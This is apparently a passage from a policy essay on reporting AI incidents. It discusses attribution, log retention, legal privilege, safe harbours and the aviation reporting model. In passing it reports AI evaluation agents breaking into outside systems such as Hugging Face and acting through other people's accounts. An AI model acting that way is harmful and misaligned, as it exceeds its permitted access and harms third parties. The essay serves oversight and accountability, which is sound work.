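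A more reliable way to tell whose agent carried out an action (attribution) would have helped Hugging Face most. On 16 July it had an intruder's logs but did not know which company to contact. Developers have published little about attribution. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's included explicit measures for tracing a model's outputs downstream.

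Records from the monitored gateways that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend would be more useful than a label that the agent carries, because a victim could ask developers to check the records for a particular address and time. A label would not be enough, because OpenAI's agents worked through other people's accounts and a customer's application on Modal. Checking these records would work well for a company's own tests but much less well for models that anyone can download.

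GovAI also wants rules to specify which data developers must preserve, because evidence can otherwise disappear before anyone knows it matters. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, warns that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and nobody would have found it if the company had deleted its test transcripts after six months. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when an investigation begins, and storing logs longer for riskier tasks.

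There is more agreement about which records to keep. Ezell and colleagues list prompts, reasoning, actions, software versions and details of the tools an agent used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and how agents passed tasks to each other. The SAFE proposal, backed by more than 120 organisations, also includes permissions and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. Records of human approvals might have settled who agreed to restart OpenAI's evaluations on 7 July.

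Developers should normally keep the raw logs. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, some experts worry about attacks on the reporting system itself. A government database of working break-in methods would be an obvious target. Privacy is another reason to limit what companies send. The incident report can describe the evidence, and investigators can ask for the parts they need.

Another recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, officials check the work, and the industry shares the lessons. OpenAI's July repair shows why someone should check, since its agents were back online within two days of the rebuild. Sharing lessons also works. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started the search that found its own break-ins. But reports are hard to compare if every authority collects them differently. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cyber reporting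 requirements, some of them duplicates. AI regulators could avoid the same problem by agreeing on a common form while there are still only a few regulators.

GovAI's remaining recommendation is to pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It is the hardest to judge because safe harbours could protect careless companies as well as honest ones.

### Candour and liability

Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly cite fear of liability and legal uncertainty as top reasons for not reporting. Firms that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. The survey measured only what physicians expected to do.

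Legal privilege already gives companies some protection. It keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of court and can extend to experts who assist the lawyers. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's response involved outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. This common arrangement gives a company grounds to withhold the experts' analysis, but in American law privilege generally does not cover the underlying facts. A reporting rule can therefore require the date of an alert or a list of affected systems without requiring the lawyers' opinion of them.

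The founder of the AI Incident Database argues that progress on safety data is likely to stall unless companies integrate their legal and engineering departments better. At Cruise, for example, engineers knew about the dragging, but the paralegal who wrote the report says he did not.

A safe harbour can protect the report or the conduct it describes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, would protect companies from liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers who volunteer for the scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages if they participate in good faith. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines a broader arrangement, in which companies receive immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosures.

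Critics can fairly object that broad immunity shields negligence. Suppose OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach promptly under a law that gave it immunity for the incident. Hugging Face could not recover its costs, even if a court would have found OpenAI careless for letting the run continue on 27 June. If the law protected only the report, Hugging Face could still sue and prove its case from alerts, logs and witnesses. This narrower protection is fairer, but it works only if the company has to preserve those records. Haykel also considers no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. By itself, it would do little to deter carelessness.

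Evidence also suggests that companies do not always need immunity. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, who can take the companies to court. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A clear, enforceable duty to report can evidently improve safety, although it may not produce the candid detail that engineers want.

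### The test case from aviation

Supporters of safe harbours often point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports about American aviation since 1975. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports and, according to Wei and Heim, has provided safety information unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence that people use the system and that investigators learn from it, but the number of reports does not show how many accidents it prevented.

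The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for railways, also run by NASA, but it has done much worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted host were evidently not enough to make the scheme succeed. Wei and Heim attribute ASRS's success partly to the FAA having involved the aviation industry early in its design.

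They doubt that AI companies would join as readily as airlines did. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A close relationship between regulator and developers could also leave the regulator too dependent on the companies it oversees. Removing names from reports would do less to hide who filed them, because there are so few frontier developers.

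Aviation's confidential reporting system is also narrower than supporters of a corporate safe harbour suggest. Airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, so the system only supplements a legal duty. A similar system for AI could require companies to report break-ins and let their employees confidentially report near misses and ignored warnings to a body that does not regulate AI. In the United States, NIST could plausibly run the confidential part.

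Such a channel could have given the OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May another place to report their concern. But their colleagues might easily have guessed who had reported it, so the channel's host would need to withhold some details even from the company.
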